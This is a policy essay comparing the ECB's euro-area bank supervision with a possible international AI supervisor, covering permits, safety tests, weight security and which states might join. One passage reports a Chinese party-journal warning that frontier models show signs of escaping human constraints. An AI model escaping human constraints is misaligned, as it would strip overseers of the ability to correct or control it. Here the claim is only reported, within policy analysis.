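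The German study and the audit both suggest that the ECB distinguishes too little between levels of risk. Haselmann and colleagues found that the ECB ended the special treatment of large banks but that risk estimates became more alike, and the auditors found that the ECB's capital requirements did not rise enough with risk. The similarity may be a coincidence, since one result concerns borrowers and the other concerns banks, but economists would expect this weakness in a central supervisor. *The architecture of supervision* (2019), an ECB working paper, lists a broader view and economies of scale among the advantages of central supervision, and distance from the bank and a lack of specialised local knowledge among its drawbacks.

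The ECB has probably been stricter on capital and risky lending than national authorities were. The evidence on bad loans is weaker because their decline has several causes. No study compares how quickly the ECB and national authorities move from advice to orders, and the auditors' findings give little reason to think the ECB is faster.

### Without a rulebook or loss records

The ECB and the national authorities applied the same capital rules, so the rules cannot explain why the ECB was stricter. The difference probably came from the ECB's distance from home politics, its staff or the 2014 review. But the rules did make its stricter judgments binding. When the ECB made a German bank raise its estimate of a borrower's risk, a formula converted the estimate into a higher risk weight and then into more capital, which the bank was legally required to hold. An international AI supervisor would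 have no such formula. If it judged a model to be more dangerous than the developer's home authority did, it would have to argue for each condition separately, and the developer and its home state could dispute every one.

The benefit of a central supervisor's distance from home politics could carry over to AI, at least in part. German supervisors favoured their largest banks, and national regulators might likewise favour the leading AI developers, which are prominent companies in their home states. If Altavilla and colleagues are right about institutions, the benefit would be smaller for a developer whose home state already has strong, independent regulators.

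Distance could also make examiners too harsh. A Dutch official gains little if a German bank has to lend less, and loses if it collapses, because the two countries share a currency. An official from a state that competes with the developer's home state in AI might be glad to see the company delayed. The developer could then reasonably say that foreign examiners were harsh for reasons unrelated to safety. Researchers have not studied this problem in bank supervision, because the euro area had little reason to worry about it.

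The lack of loss records would make such an accusation hard to answer. Haselmann and colleagues had years of data on which loans had failed, so they could show that banks under the ECB held more capital against loans that were no riskier, and that the large banks' earlier optimism had been wrong. Serious accidents with AI are too few and too varied for that kind of check, and a developer may replace a model before anyone has learned much about how it fails. Banking has a similar difficulty on a smaller scale with newer kinds of risk, for which Scope Ratings notes there is little historical data. If an AI supervisor demanded six more weeks of tests, neither it nor the company could prove whether the risk justified the delay.

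Before transferring any authority, states could still test whether home authorities favour their own developers. The German comparison worked because two supervisors judged banks' estimates for the same borrower. Any institute can test a downloadable model, so institutes in several states could each examine the same ten models and record the conditions they would have imposed before release. If each institute regularly asked less of its own country's models than the others did, that would suggest favouritism. If not, the case for a stricter central body would be weaker. The exercise would probably understate favouritism, since a state has most reason to protect its leading companies' newest models, which those companies seldom release for download.

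The 2014 review is the easiest part of the SSM to copy, because states could subject every leading developer to the same examination before a new supervisor starts work. Banks prepared for the ECB by lending less, which made them somewhat safer, but a developer that expected strict tests in a year's time might release its next model early or publish the weights before anyone could stop it. The examination would therefore have to cover any model released after governments announced the tests.

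Risky activity might also move to less strictly supervised firms, as Haselmann and colleagues found in Germany. When a risky borrower moved from a large bank to a small one, the possible loss was limited to the loan. If a small company took over dangerous research that a large developer had given up, the harm could be just as great. The international supervisor would need to follow the activity as well as the firm, which is a further reason to set some tests for developers of every size.

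By 2021 the ECB had binding powers, a common rulebook and seven years of experience, yet the audit found that it had not escalated its response to some long-standing weaknesses. An AI supervisor with vaguer rules and more powerful home states would have more reasons to hesitate. Its founding agreement could make hesitation less likely by fixing the next step in advance. For example, if a developer had not fixed a serious security weakness within 60 days, it could not begin another large training run until the supervisor had confirmed the fix.

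## What governments keep when supervision moves up

The evidence that the ECB has been stricter concerns prudential supervision, the only task that governments moved to it. They kept responsibility for preventing money laundering and insuring deposits. For failed banks they created a separate EU body, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), but national law still applies to any bank that the SRB declines to handle. An ECB supervisor told a parliamentary committee in December 2017 that leaving both supervision and crisis management to the states had threatened to undermine the monetary union. By then the ECB had been supervising banks for three years, but much of the cost of a failure still fell on the bank's home state.

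### Who decides and who pays

| Task | Who decides | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a large bank is sound | The ECB | The banks, through fees |
| Declaring a large bank failing | Normally the ECB | Depends on how authorities wind it up |
| Winding up a failed bank | The SRB if it sees a public interest, otherwise the home state | Shareholders and creditors first, then a fund paid for by euro area banks, or national funds and taxpayers |
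| Insuring deposits up to €100,000 | Each state's scheme, under EU rules | That state's banks, and in practice its government if the scheme runs short |
| Preventing money laundering | National authorities | The bank, its customers and its home state |

When one authority decides and another pays for the consequences, their incentives differ. Suppose that closing a weak bank today would cost its home state €1 billion. If the bank stays open for another year, it has a 60% chance of recovering at no cost to the state and a 40% chance of failing at a cost of €2 billion. The expected cost of waiting is €0.8 billion, so the state would rather wait. A central supervisor saves nothing by waiting and would take the blame if the bank failed later, so it would rather close the bank now.

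The split between who supervises and who pays is partly deliberate, because it weakens the old motive for supervisors to go easy on banks. But the state that pays still has a reason to resist supervision, and it can use its other powers to do so.

Separate authorities also have to exchange information quickly when a bank is failing. In the SSM's early years, the European Court of Auditors found that the ECB had built a substantial framework for managing crises. But the auditors warned that unfinished arrangements with the SRB and other authorities could delay and restrict information sharing, according to *Crisis management by the European Central Bank*, a summary of their report.

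### ABLV

ABLV, Latvia's third-largest bank, was under direct ECB supervision. On 16 February 2018 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) published a finding that ABLV was a "primary money laundering concern". It also proposed a rule barring American banks from keeping accounts for ABLV, which would have cut it off from most dollar payments.

Customers withdrew their money before the rule could take effect. Koranyi and Gelzis (2018) report in *ECB pulls the plug on Latvia's failing ABLV Bank* that the managers could not raise enough cash or produce a survival plan, although central bankers had offered emergency loans. On 23 February, a week after FinCEN's notice, the ECB declared the bank failing or likely to fail because it lacked the funds to meet further withdrawals (ECB 2018). The SRB saw no public interest in handling the case, so it left the bank to be dealt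 with under Latvian law and its subsidiary under Luxembourg law. A Luxembourg court at first refused to liquidate the subsidiary, because a supervisor's finding that a bank is likely to fail does not by itself meet the national conditions for closing it.

In Latvia, ABLV liquidated itself while supervisors checked where its creditors' money came from. These checks led to criminal proceedings against managers and shareholders, and prosecutors have charged eight people with laundering €2.1 billion, according to the Latvian Ministry of Finance. FinCEN later withdrew both its finding and the proposed rule, which had never become final.

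The ECB was responsible for ABLV's soundness, but the threat to the bank came from suspected crimes that the Latvian authorities were responsible for preventing. The United States, which is outside the SSM, acted first, and Latvia and the bank's creditors bore most of the consequences. If the charges are well founded, the American finding helped Europe, and the fault lies with a system in which no European authority had acted on the same facts in time.

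It is hard to say whether the ECB would have done better with its own money laundering powers. The ECB made an exception to its usual secrecy and published its assessment of the Luxembourg subsidiary, with the confidential parts blanked out. *'Failing or Likely to Fail' Assessment of ABLV Bank Luxembourg* (2019) warns that the published text may not give a full view of the supervisory history, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the ECB had pressed the bank before February 2018.

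### Two banks in Veneto

The ECB had supervised Veneto Banca and Banca Popolare di Vicenza, two regional lenders in north-eastern Italy, since 2014. On 23 June 2017 it declared both failing or likely to fail. The Single Resolution Board decided the same day that the wider economy could replace the services the banks provided and that their failure was unlikely to do much harm to financial stability, so Italian insolvency law applied to both.

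Two days later the Italian government put them into liquidation and sold their healthy business to Intesa Sanpaolo, one of Italy's largest banks, for one euro. The government gave Intesa about €4.8 billion in cash and added guarantees of up to about €12 billion, mainly to cover losses on the parts Intesa did not buy. Shareholders and junior bondholders lost their money, but depositors and senior bondholders did not.

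Under the SRB's rules, shareholders and creditors normally have to absorb losses equal to at least 8% of a bank's liabilities before the common fund can pay anything. Senior bondholders might therefore have lost money if the SRB had taken on the two banks. National liquidation allowed Italy to protect them with aid that required, and received, the European Commission's approval.

The SRB and the Italian government disagreed about how much harm the failures would do, and both may have been right. The SRB was concerned with financial stability, which two medium-sized banks were unlikely to threaten. Italy told the Commission that a disorderly closure would hurt the regional economy, where many families and small firms relied on these banks. The ECB's finding stood and the banks closed, but Italy chose who took the losses and used taxpayers' money in the process. European leaders had wanted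 to end such rescues when they agreed on common supervision in 2012.

Italy could complain that a decision by officials in Frankfurt had exposed its taxpayers to almost €17 billion in cash and guarantees. But there was a case for letting Italy pay, because the banks had made most of their bad loans before 2014, while Italian authorities supervised them. Governments with sounder banks have resisted common deposit insurance for the same reason. They fear paying for losses that built up under someone else's supervision.

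### Mergers after the ECB has approved them

When the ECB reviews a proposal to buy a large stake in a bank, it checks, among other things, the buyer's reputation and finances and the people who would run the bank. EU law bars supervisors from considering whether the market needs the deal. The ECB's test therefore leaves out jobs, the location of the headquarters and national ownership, all of which governments care about.

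In November 2024 the Italian bank UniCredit made an offer for a domestic rival, Banco BPM, and the ECB authorised it the following March. In April 2025 the Italian government set conditions on the deal under its "golden power", a law that lets it block or restrict deals in strategic sectors. Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026), a legal guide, lists four. UniCredit had to keep up its ratio of loans to deposits in Italy for five years, maintain its lending to large projects, keep investing in Italian securities through the fund manager Anima, and leave Russia by a set date.

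Italy justified the condition on loans as a matter of national security, but it was in effect a rule about how much a bank should lend, so it overlapped with the ECB's own work. Suppose a bank has €100 billion in Italian deposits and €85 billion in Italian loans. If customers deposit another €10 billion, the bank must lend €8.5 billion more in Italy to keep the same ratio of loans to deposits. The ECB might want the bank to lend less if borrowers were getting into trouble, and the bank could not easily do both.

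The European Commission had cleared the merger under competition law and warned that Italy's separate decree might break EU law (Eunews, 2025). In July 2025 an administrative court in Rome struck down the conditions on the loan ratio and project lending but upheld those on Russia and Anima. UniCredit withdrew its offer that month. In November the European Commission (2025) sent Italy a letter of formal notice, the first step towards a lawsuit, partly because the golden power overlaps with the ECB's exclusive competences. A spokeswoman denied that the letter concerned any particular deal, but the law dates from 2012 and the Commission acted only after Italy had used it against UniCredit (Eunews, *Commission opens infringement procedure over Italy's use of Golden Power on banks*, 2025).

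Italy's economy minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, told the Commission that only member states have authority over financial security, Il Sole 24 Ore reports. The EU treaties leave national security to member states, so the dispute is about how far a government can extend that term to bank lending.

In January 2026 Italy changed the law so that it can impose conditions on a financial deal only after any required review by the Commission or the ECB is finished. D'Amario, Valoti and Lobaccaro, lawyers at Linklaters, point out that Italy can still intervene afterwards if it thinks those reviews don't adequately protect its essential interests, and that the new rules might not have changed the outcome for Banco BPM. The Commission's case was still open on 31 March 2026, according to the Italian Department for European Affairs' *Procedure d'infrazione avviate nei confronti dell'Italia* (2026). UniCredit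 has already abandoned the offer, whether or not the Commission wins.

Germany used weaker means against UniCredit's pursuit of Commerzbank, which began in 2024. The German state still owned part of Commerzbank after rescuing it in the financial crisis, and it publicly opposed the takeover. In June 2026 it refused to sell its shares to UniCredit because the offer did not include an adequate premium. It also rejected what it called an "aggressive approach" and stressed Commerzbank's importance as an employer and as a lender to smaller firms, according to Xinhua's *German government rejects Italian bank's takeover offer for Commerzbank* (2026).

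In October the ECB allowed UniCredit to go above 30% of Commerzbank with no upper limit (trend.at, *UniCredit*, 2026). Berlin dropped its opposition a month later, once UniCredit had secured almost half of the shares. Under the agreement, UniCredit's enlarged German business will keep its headquarters and stock market listing in Frankfurt, and UniCredit will appoint Germans to its own board. Germany gave up its demand to name two members of Commerzbank's supervisory board (Gulf Times, *UniCredit, Germany reach deal on Commerzbank takeover*, 2026). By 3 December UniCredit held 46.3% of Commerzbank directly and 49.65% including financial instruments (trend.at, *Unicredit stockt Commerzbank-Anteil weiter auf*, 2026).

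Italy had a legal power to set conditions and UniCredit's bid ended, whereas Germany had a minority stake and political influence and got only some of what it wanted. Two cases can't prove that the legal power explains the different outcomes, since UniCredit's strategy and the prices of the two banks also mattered. Neither government was trying to make a bank less safe. But both cases suggest that a government will use whatever powers it has left when a supervisor approves a deal without considering something the government cares about.

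### How long a gap stays open

Defenders of the SSM can reply that governments had to start somewhere and can close the gaps later. The best example is the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which the Commission proposed in July 2021, more than three years after ABLV collapsed. Legislators adopted the law in 2024, the authority opened in 2025, and it will begin direct supervision in 2028, about ten years after the American finding.

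The response to the Veneto failures took about as long. In June 2025, eight years after Italy's rescue, EU negotiators agreed on rules that should bring more medium-sized banks under the common procedure for failures. Governments have still not adopted a common deposit insurance scheme, which the Commission proposed in 2015.

Governments can move faster when they are afraid. The Single Resolution Board gained its full powers in January 2016, little more than a year after the Single Supervisory Mechanism started, because the euro crisis was still recent and governments had negotiated the two close together. The designers of an AI agreement should therefore settle related tasks in the same negotiation if possible. A ten-year delay would also do more harm in AI than in banking, because training compute, at its recent rate of growth, rises at least a millionfold in that time, and a rule written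 for the first year would have little relevance to the models of the tenth.

### Sorting the AI tasks

A task suits an international supervisor if the harm it prevents crosses borders, foreign examiners can check the facts, and the home state can give up the decision without losing control of its army, budget or courts. Few tasks meet all three conditions. The table gives a likely division of tasks between the supervisor and governments.

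| Task | Likely holder | Reason | Effect on the international supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | International supervisor | Examiners from several states can repeat a test on the same copy of a model | Part of its own work |
| Permits for large training runs | International supervisor | There are few such runs, and a company refused in one state could move to another | Part of its own work |
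| Protection of model weights | Both | Theft endangers other states, but the defences may involve the home state's secrets | It may see only part of the evidence |
| Export controls | Home state | They belong to foreign and trade policy | The home state can withhold a model that the supervisor has approved |
| Military use | Home state | Armed forces will not show rivals their systems | The home state can move a project out of the supervisor's reach |
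| Criminal law | Each state | Police and courts are national | A state can prosecute staff who give secrets to inspectors |
| Compensation for harm | Each state | Victims sue in national courts under national law | A state can make its company pay too little or too much |
| Subsidies | Home state | Parliaments control public money | The home state can pay for a project that the supervisor wants to slow down |

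The powers that governments keep can make oversight stricter or looser. In June 2026, for example, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. An international supervisor could tolerate a home state stricter than itself, although users in other countries might object to losing a product their own governments considered safe. The greater danger is a home state that uses its powers to let its company do what the supervisor has forbidden.

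Compensation is the closest parallel to the Veneto banks. Suppose the international supervisor approves a model and criminals use it to disable hospitals in several countries, causing €10 billion in damage. If the developer can pay only €2 billion, the victims or their governments bear the other €8 billion, although they had little or no say in the approval. The developer's home state could make this worse by passing a law that treats the supervisor's approval as a complete defence in its courts. A common fund financed by the developers, like the one banks finance for bank failures, would reduce the problem, but without records of past losses its designers would have to guess how large to make it.

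If the supervisor delays a model for six months, the home state loses tax revenue and perhaps a military advantage, while the other members lose much less. The other members could easily vote for the delay, and the home state would have good reason to look for a way around it.

### How a home state could undo a refusal

Suppose a developer asks the international supervisor for a permit to train its next model. The inspectors find that the company protects its weights badly, and the supervisor refuses the permit until the company fixes this, which will take about six months. The home state does not want to wait, and the agreement does not cover military projects.

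1. The defence ministry orders the same model from the company and classifies the training run as a military project.
2. The company no longer needs the permit, so it starts training on the original date, with the same staff and the same computers.
3. The ministry uses secrecy law to stop the company from telling the inspectors anything about the run.
4. Four months later the ministry lets the company offer a version of the finished model to the public. The company submits that version to the supervisor for the usual tests.

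The home state has broken no rule. The supervisor can still refuse the release, but it refused the permit because thieves might steal the weights, and the weights have now existed for some time behind the same poor defences. If a hostile group has taken a copy, people in other countries may be harmed by a decision the home state made alone.

The agreement could close this route by requiring a permit for every run above a certain size, whoever ordered it. For military runs, inspectors with security clearance might check only how the company protects the weights, not what the model is for. Military powers would probably still refuse, since rivals could learn something even from a run's size and date.

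Italy's new law contains a weaker rule that states might accept. The home state could keep its power to exempt a project, but it would have to wait until the supervisor finished its review and then give the other members its reasons in writing. As the Italian lawyers noted about their own case, a determined government can still intervene, but it would have to do so openly and after reading the inspectors' findings.

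If a home government exempted a training run that the supervisor had refused, the agreement could also make that government liable for harm the resulting model did abroad. Victims of a crime committed with AI would have trouble proving which model the criminals used, especially if several similar ones were in circulation. The agreement could therefore presume that the exempted model was responsible unless the government showed otherwise, but governments that expected to use the exemption would be the least willing to agree to this.

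## Which states would have to agree

A rule that made governments pay for harm from models they had exempted would bind only the governments that signed it. Euro area governments had signed most of the agreements they needed for the SSM long before the 2012 crisis. States that wanted a common AI supervisor would start with much less in place, and the supervisor would have few leading developers to supervise unless the United States joined.

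### The legal basis of the SSM

Article 127(6) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the Council to give the ECB specific tasks in supervising banks and other financial firms, except insurers, if every government agrees. Governments wrote the clause into the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 and left it unused for two decades. Because the clause already existed, they could make the ECB the supervisor of euro area banks in 2013 without a new treaty or a round of ratifications.

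Some of the governments that had to agree, such as Britain and Sweden, meant to stay outside the SSM. They worried that the participating states would vote as a bloc in the European Banking Authority, which drafts detailed rules for banks across the EU. They obtained a voting rule under which the authority's main decisions also need a majority among the states outside the SSM. States that tried to set up an AI supervisor through a body that works by consensus, such as the G20, would probably have to make similar concessions to members that did not plan to join.

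The ECB's decisions bind banks directly, without any national law in between. Under the rules in its *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision* (2026), the ECB can fine a bank up to twice the profit it made or the loss it avoided by breaking a directly applicable EU rule, or up to 10% of its annual turnover. If the bank is a subsidiary, the turnover is that of the whole group. A bank that saved €300 million by breaking a rule, in a group with a turnover of €8 billion, could be fined up to €600 million on the first basis or €800 million on the second. The ECB cannot fine the bank's managers, but it can require the national authority to open proceedings against them.

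A bank that objects to a decision has a month to ask for a review by five outside experts, who give an opinion within two months. The Supervisory Board must consider the opinion but need not follow it. By the ECB's count, the experts finished 44 opinions from 2014 to 2025. They found eight requests inadmissible, proposed keeping the decision unchanged in 24 cases, and proposed different content, better reasoning or withdrawal in 12. Those 12 were a third of the cases they examined in substance, which suggests that the review is more than a formality, but in 2025 they backed the ECB in all five of their opinions.

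The bank can also sue in the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice. Bobić notes that a bank has little difficulty getting a hearing when the ECB has addressed the decision to it. If the ECB or its staff cause damage unlawfully, the ECB must pay compensation. National judges have a much smaller role. Where national law requires a judge's approval for an inspection, the judge may check that the ECB's decision is authentic and that the use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not ask whether the inspection is necessary or demand the ECB's file.

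German and French judges accept that limit on what they can examine because the EU Court of Justice can examine the rest. An American judge asked to let foreign inspectors into a laboratory in San Francisco would have no such court to rely on, and would probably want to see the reasons for the inspection.

### Close cooperation

An EU state that keeps its own currency can join the SSM through an arrangement called close cooperation, under Article 7 of the SSM Regulation. The state promises that its supervisor will follow the ECB's guidelines and requests, passes a law obliging the supervisor to adopt any measure the ECB asks for, and gives the ECB the information it needs to examine the state's banks fully. The ECB then sends instructions to the national supervisor, which issues the orders to the banks.

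Such a state has a seat on the Supervisory Board but none on the Governing Council, which can block the board's drafts. The law compensates for this with a generous right to leave. After three years a state can ask to leave, and the ECB must release it within three months. If the state disagrees with a draft decision, it has five working days to tell the Governing Council, which must respond within five more. The state can then end the cooperation immediately and ignore the decision. The ECB can expel a state that disregards its instructions, 15 days after a warning. A state that has left cannot return for three years.

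The legislators wrote in the preamble that states should use these safeguards only in exceptional cases, and that nobody should treat them as a precedent for other areas of EU policy. That is in some tension with the ECB official's view that the SSM could be a model elsewhere.

Only Bulgaria and Croatia have used close cooperation. Both entered on 1 October 2020 while preparing to adopt the euro, which Croatia did in 2023 and Bulgaria in 2026. Joining changed relatively little for Bulgaria. According to the ECB, three of its significant banks belonged to Belgian, Greek and Italian groups already under ECB supervision, and the fourth, DSK Bank, belonged to a Hungarian group. Sweden, Denmark, Poland, Hungary, Czechia and Romania have never joined, and no state has used the arrangement as a permanent alternative to the euro.

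For AI, the most useful part of the euro area model is the supervisor's power to instruct national authorities. An international supervisor could tell an American authority what to order, and the authority could issue the order under American law. The company could then sue in an American court, so the states would not need a common one. However, the judge could examine the order but might have no authority over the supervisor that had asked for it. Even inside the EU, Bobić points out, the Court of Justice has not yet settled whether it would review an ECB instruction behind a national order.

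The right to leave would do far more damage in AI than in banking. If Bulgaria had left the SSM, the ECB would have lost a few banks, most of them subsidiaries of groups it would still have supervised. If the United States could leave within ten working days of an unwelcome draft decision, the supervisor would risk losing most of its companies each time it was strict. Arms control treaties usually require longer notice. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months, and the 1987 treaty on American and Soviet missiles required six. An AI agreement could require a year's notice and keep models under supervision if their training began before the notice.

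### Shared supervisors outside the euro area

Three other groups of states share a bank supervisor. The eight states of the West African Monetary Union, which include Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire, agreed on a common Banking Commission in 1990. Cameroon and five other Central African states agreed on a similar one that year. The Eastern Caribbean Central Bank, founded in 1983, supervises the banks of eight small island states and territories.

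All three groups are currency unions, like the euro area, which probably helps explain why they share bank supervision. A central bank that lends to troubled banks in several states needs to know whether those banks are sound, and one state's careless supervision can cost the others money through the shared currency. The two African commissions also followed a wave of bank failures in the 1980s, much as the SSM followed the euro crisis. States with AI developers have no shared institution that loses money when one of them supervises its developers badly.

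States have transferred other kinds of supervision to supranational bodies without sharing a currency. The European Securities and Markets Authority has directly supervised credit rating agencies across the whole EU since 2011, and the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority will cover non-euro states too. The EU's aviation safety agency approves aircraft designs for the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland. Switzerland accepts the EU Court's rulings on the validity of the agency's decisions under an agreement that gives Swiss airlines access to the EU market.

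The Swiss case is the most encouraging for AI, since a state outside the EU accepted a foreign regulator and a foreign court in return for something it wanted. But Switzerland is a small country next to a very large market, and a state that is home to most of the leading AI companies has less need of anyone else's approval.

### What a host state can do alone

A state can supervise part of a foreign company without the consent of the company's home state, if enough of the company is on its territory. In 2025 the ECB supervised 14 subsidiaries of banks from outside the EU. They held €1.9 trillion in assets, 7% of the assets under its supervision, and looked after securities worth €17 trillion for their customers, 38% of the total. Each subsidiary is a separate company with its own capital, managers and accounts, so the ECB can examine it like any other bank, but the ECB has no authority over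 the parent in New York or London.

Banks have reasons to put as little as possible into the local company. When they moved business out of London after Brexit, the ECB had to prevent "empty-shell structures", local companies with a licence but little else. From 11 January 2027, a further EU rule will require banking groups from outside the EU to have a physical presence in the EU if they take deposits, lend or give guarantees there.

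The Icelandic bank Landsbanki collected savings online in Britain and the Netherlands under the name Icesave. It operated there through branches rather than local companies, so Iceland was responsible for supervising it. When it failed in 2008, the British and Dutch governments paid their own savers and then argued with Iceland for years over who should bear the cost.

An AI developer can serve a country without even a branch there, since customers can reach a model on servers abroad. But Google DeepMind, whose parent company is American, has its headquarters in London, which gives Britain a large research laboratory to inspect. Other developers have sales offices or rent data centres in Europe. At those data centres, a host authority could check how the company guards the weights, whether its safety filters work and how fast it reports incidents. It could not inspect a training run in Texas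 or a model that only the company's American staff use.

Copying the rule on physical presence would give a host authority more to inspect. But while a bank's capital makes the place where it is held safer, storing a model's weights in Frankfurt, Dublin and Tokyo would give thieves three more places to steal them from. A host authority would do better to require a local office with staff who can answer for the company, and to test the model remotely.

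A host can also use access to its market as leverage. Suppose a developer earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU and the authorities delay a model for three months. If all its EU sales stopped for that time, it would lose about 6% of a year's revenue. The actual loss would be smaller because older models would stay on sale. Many companies would rather run some extra tests than lose that revenue. But a company that thought the tests would hold back its next model might accept the loss, or release the model everywhere except the EU.

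### Possible memberships

The ten developers compared earlier show how much depends on who joins. The table sorts them by headquarters.

| Members | Developers inside | Developers outside |
|---|---|---|
| The EU | Mistral | The other nine |
| The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and other allies | Mistral | The other nine |
| The same states and the United States | Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon | ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot |
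| The same states, the United States and China | All ten | None |

Extending an agreement among EU states to every other American ally would bring in DeepMind's laboratory in the UK, but no additional country where a leading developer is based. Otherwise, it would only enlarge the joint market.

### The EU alone

The EU could act soonest, because it already has a law, a court and an office in the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under the AI Act the Commission can demand information, test a model, and restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, compared with a limit of 10% of turnover for banks under the ECB.

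France is the only member state that is home to one of the ten developers, Mistral, so it would bear most of any loss of national control. It might still prefer a European supervisor to a strict national one if the same body also supervised Mistral's American competitors in Europe. The United States would not need to join or even approve. The EU would supervise the nine foreign developers only as a host authority, which would limit its powers over them.

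An independent agency of the kind Pavlidis proposes would face a legal difficulty that the ECB did not. The ECB's supervisory powers rest on a specific treaty clause, and the treaties contain no such clause for AI. The EU passed the AI Act mainly under its general power to harmonise the single market, and the EU's court limits how much discretion the legislature may give to an agency that the treaties do not mention. Keeping supervision inside the Commission avoids that problem, but it leaves the decisions with politicians who also negotiate trade with Washington.

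### A coalition of allies

Britain is seeking a wider agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes the Manchester Compact, which Andy Burnham hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Under its four parts, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should benefit while dangerous people are kept away from the technology. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami and will offer its expertise to other countries.

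Andy Burnham has not proposed an international supervisor or a power to stop a release. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants an international agreement before it legislates at home, so it may reach the talks without a strong national authority of its own. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of an analysis by Politico, compares the plan with Gordon Brown's use of the G20 to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Brown's 2009 London summit set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators but has no power over any bank, so even a successful AI agreement on that model would leave supervision with each state.

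A White House official said the United States would press other G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, Stan reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026). The administration would like other countries to follow its policy, but its officials disagree about what that policy should be, according to Curi's *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026).

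The United States does accept some oversight of AI developers. An executive order of June 2026 gives the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release, under a formally voluntary framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, an analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

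Companies also made voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The government is to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. An administration that can already hold back a model by order has little reason to share that power with others.

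On 17 June, five days after the order against Anthropic, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set rules for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). In November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

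If Congress passed such a law, the United States would have a national authority that an international authority could instruct, as the ECB instructed Bulgaria's bank supervisor. It would also have less need for an international authority. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but a law would still need Trump's signature, and a treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

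A coalition would have to offer Washington something as attractive as shared rescue money was to euro area governments in 2012. It could offer American companies one set of tests that every member accepted, in place of separate tests in Brussels, London and Tokyo. It could also offer to apply American chip export limits more strictly, which would matter to an administration that extended those limits in November to overseas data centres supplying Chinese companies. Because of the June order, American allies might want Washington to promise not to cut them off from models the common supervisor had approved.

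Voting rights would be harder to settle. Malta's and Germany's supervisors each have one vote on the SSM's Supervisory Board. The United States would be very unlikely to accept one vote among a dozen on the future of its own companies. It holds about a sixth of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, enough to block the largest decisions, which need 85%. A similar veto might persuade it to join an AI coalition, but would also let it protect its companies from the supervisor. One compromise would be to let the United States block new rules but not decisions about individual companies.

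### With the United States and China

A coalition without China would not cover ByteDance, Alibaba or Moonshot, which makes the best downloadable model in the world. China has publicly taken the risks of AI more seriously this year. In November its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The same month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Neither statement commits China to letting foreign inspectors into its companies. China has proposed its own international organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025 as a forum for cooperation and shared development.

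China might join a common supervisor to gain a say over American developers and relief from US chip controls. The United States has a reason to refuse, since it would be easing its main limit on a rival in exchange for promises that are hard to check. Rosenbacke and colleagues report Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a July dialogue, describes the two countries as moving further apart.

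The 1987 missile treaty, which Rosenbacke and colleagues cite as proof that rivals can inspect each other, covered objects that inspectors could count. Its inspections ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. The United States and China seem more likely to agree to something narrower than supervision, such as advance notice of very large training runs, a duty to report the theft of weights, and an agreed set of tests that each side runs on its own models to see whether they help with biological weapons.

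### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify states, which avoids having foreign officials give orders to companies. The organisation would check whether a state's rules for its AI developers, and its enforcement of them, meet an agreed standard. Members would not import products that depend on AI from uncertified states or export specialised AI chips to those states.

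Aviation already works partly like this. The US aviation regulator rates other countries' safety authorities, and airlines from a country with a poor rating cannot add flights to the United States. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021. It restored the rating in September 2023, after Mexico had changed its law and oversight, and never had to inspect a Mexican airline on its own authority.

States would find certification easier to accept than an ECB for AI, because each would still give orders to its own companies. Certification resembles the ECB's oversight of national authorities, but without the power to take over supervision of a company. It would be hard to enforce against a state that everyone depends on. Mexico needed the American market, but if the certifying body found American supervision inadequate, its members would have to give up American models and lose American chips, and few would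 do that over a failed review. The penalty would also hit every company in the state for one authority's neglect of one developer. A supervisor that could take over supervision of that developer would do less damage, if the state let it.

### Inspecting training runs

Belfield's proposal for an International AI Agency starts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material to confirm that states are not diverting it to weapons. The new agency would harmonise national rules on frontier AI and monitor how states apply them. It would grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes, starting with joint evaluations and shared safeguards, then adding monitoring and finally trial inspections of data centres. States without a certified regime could not import advanced chips, an incentive close to the one Trager and colleagues chose.

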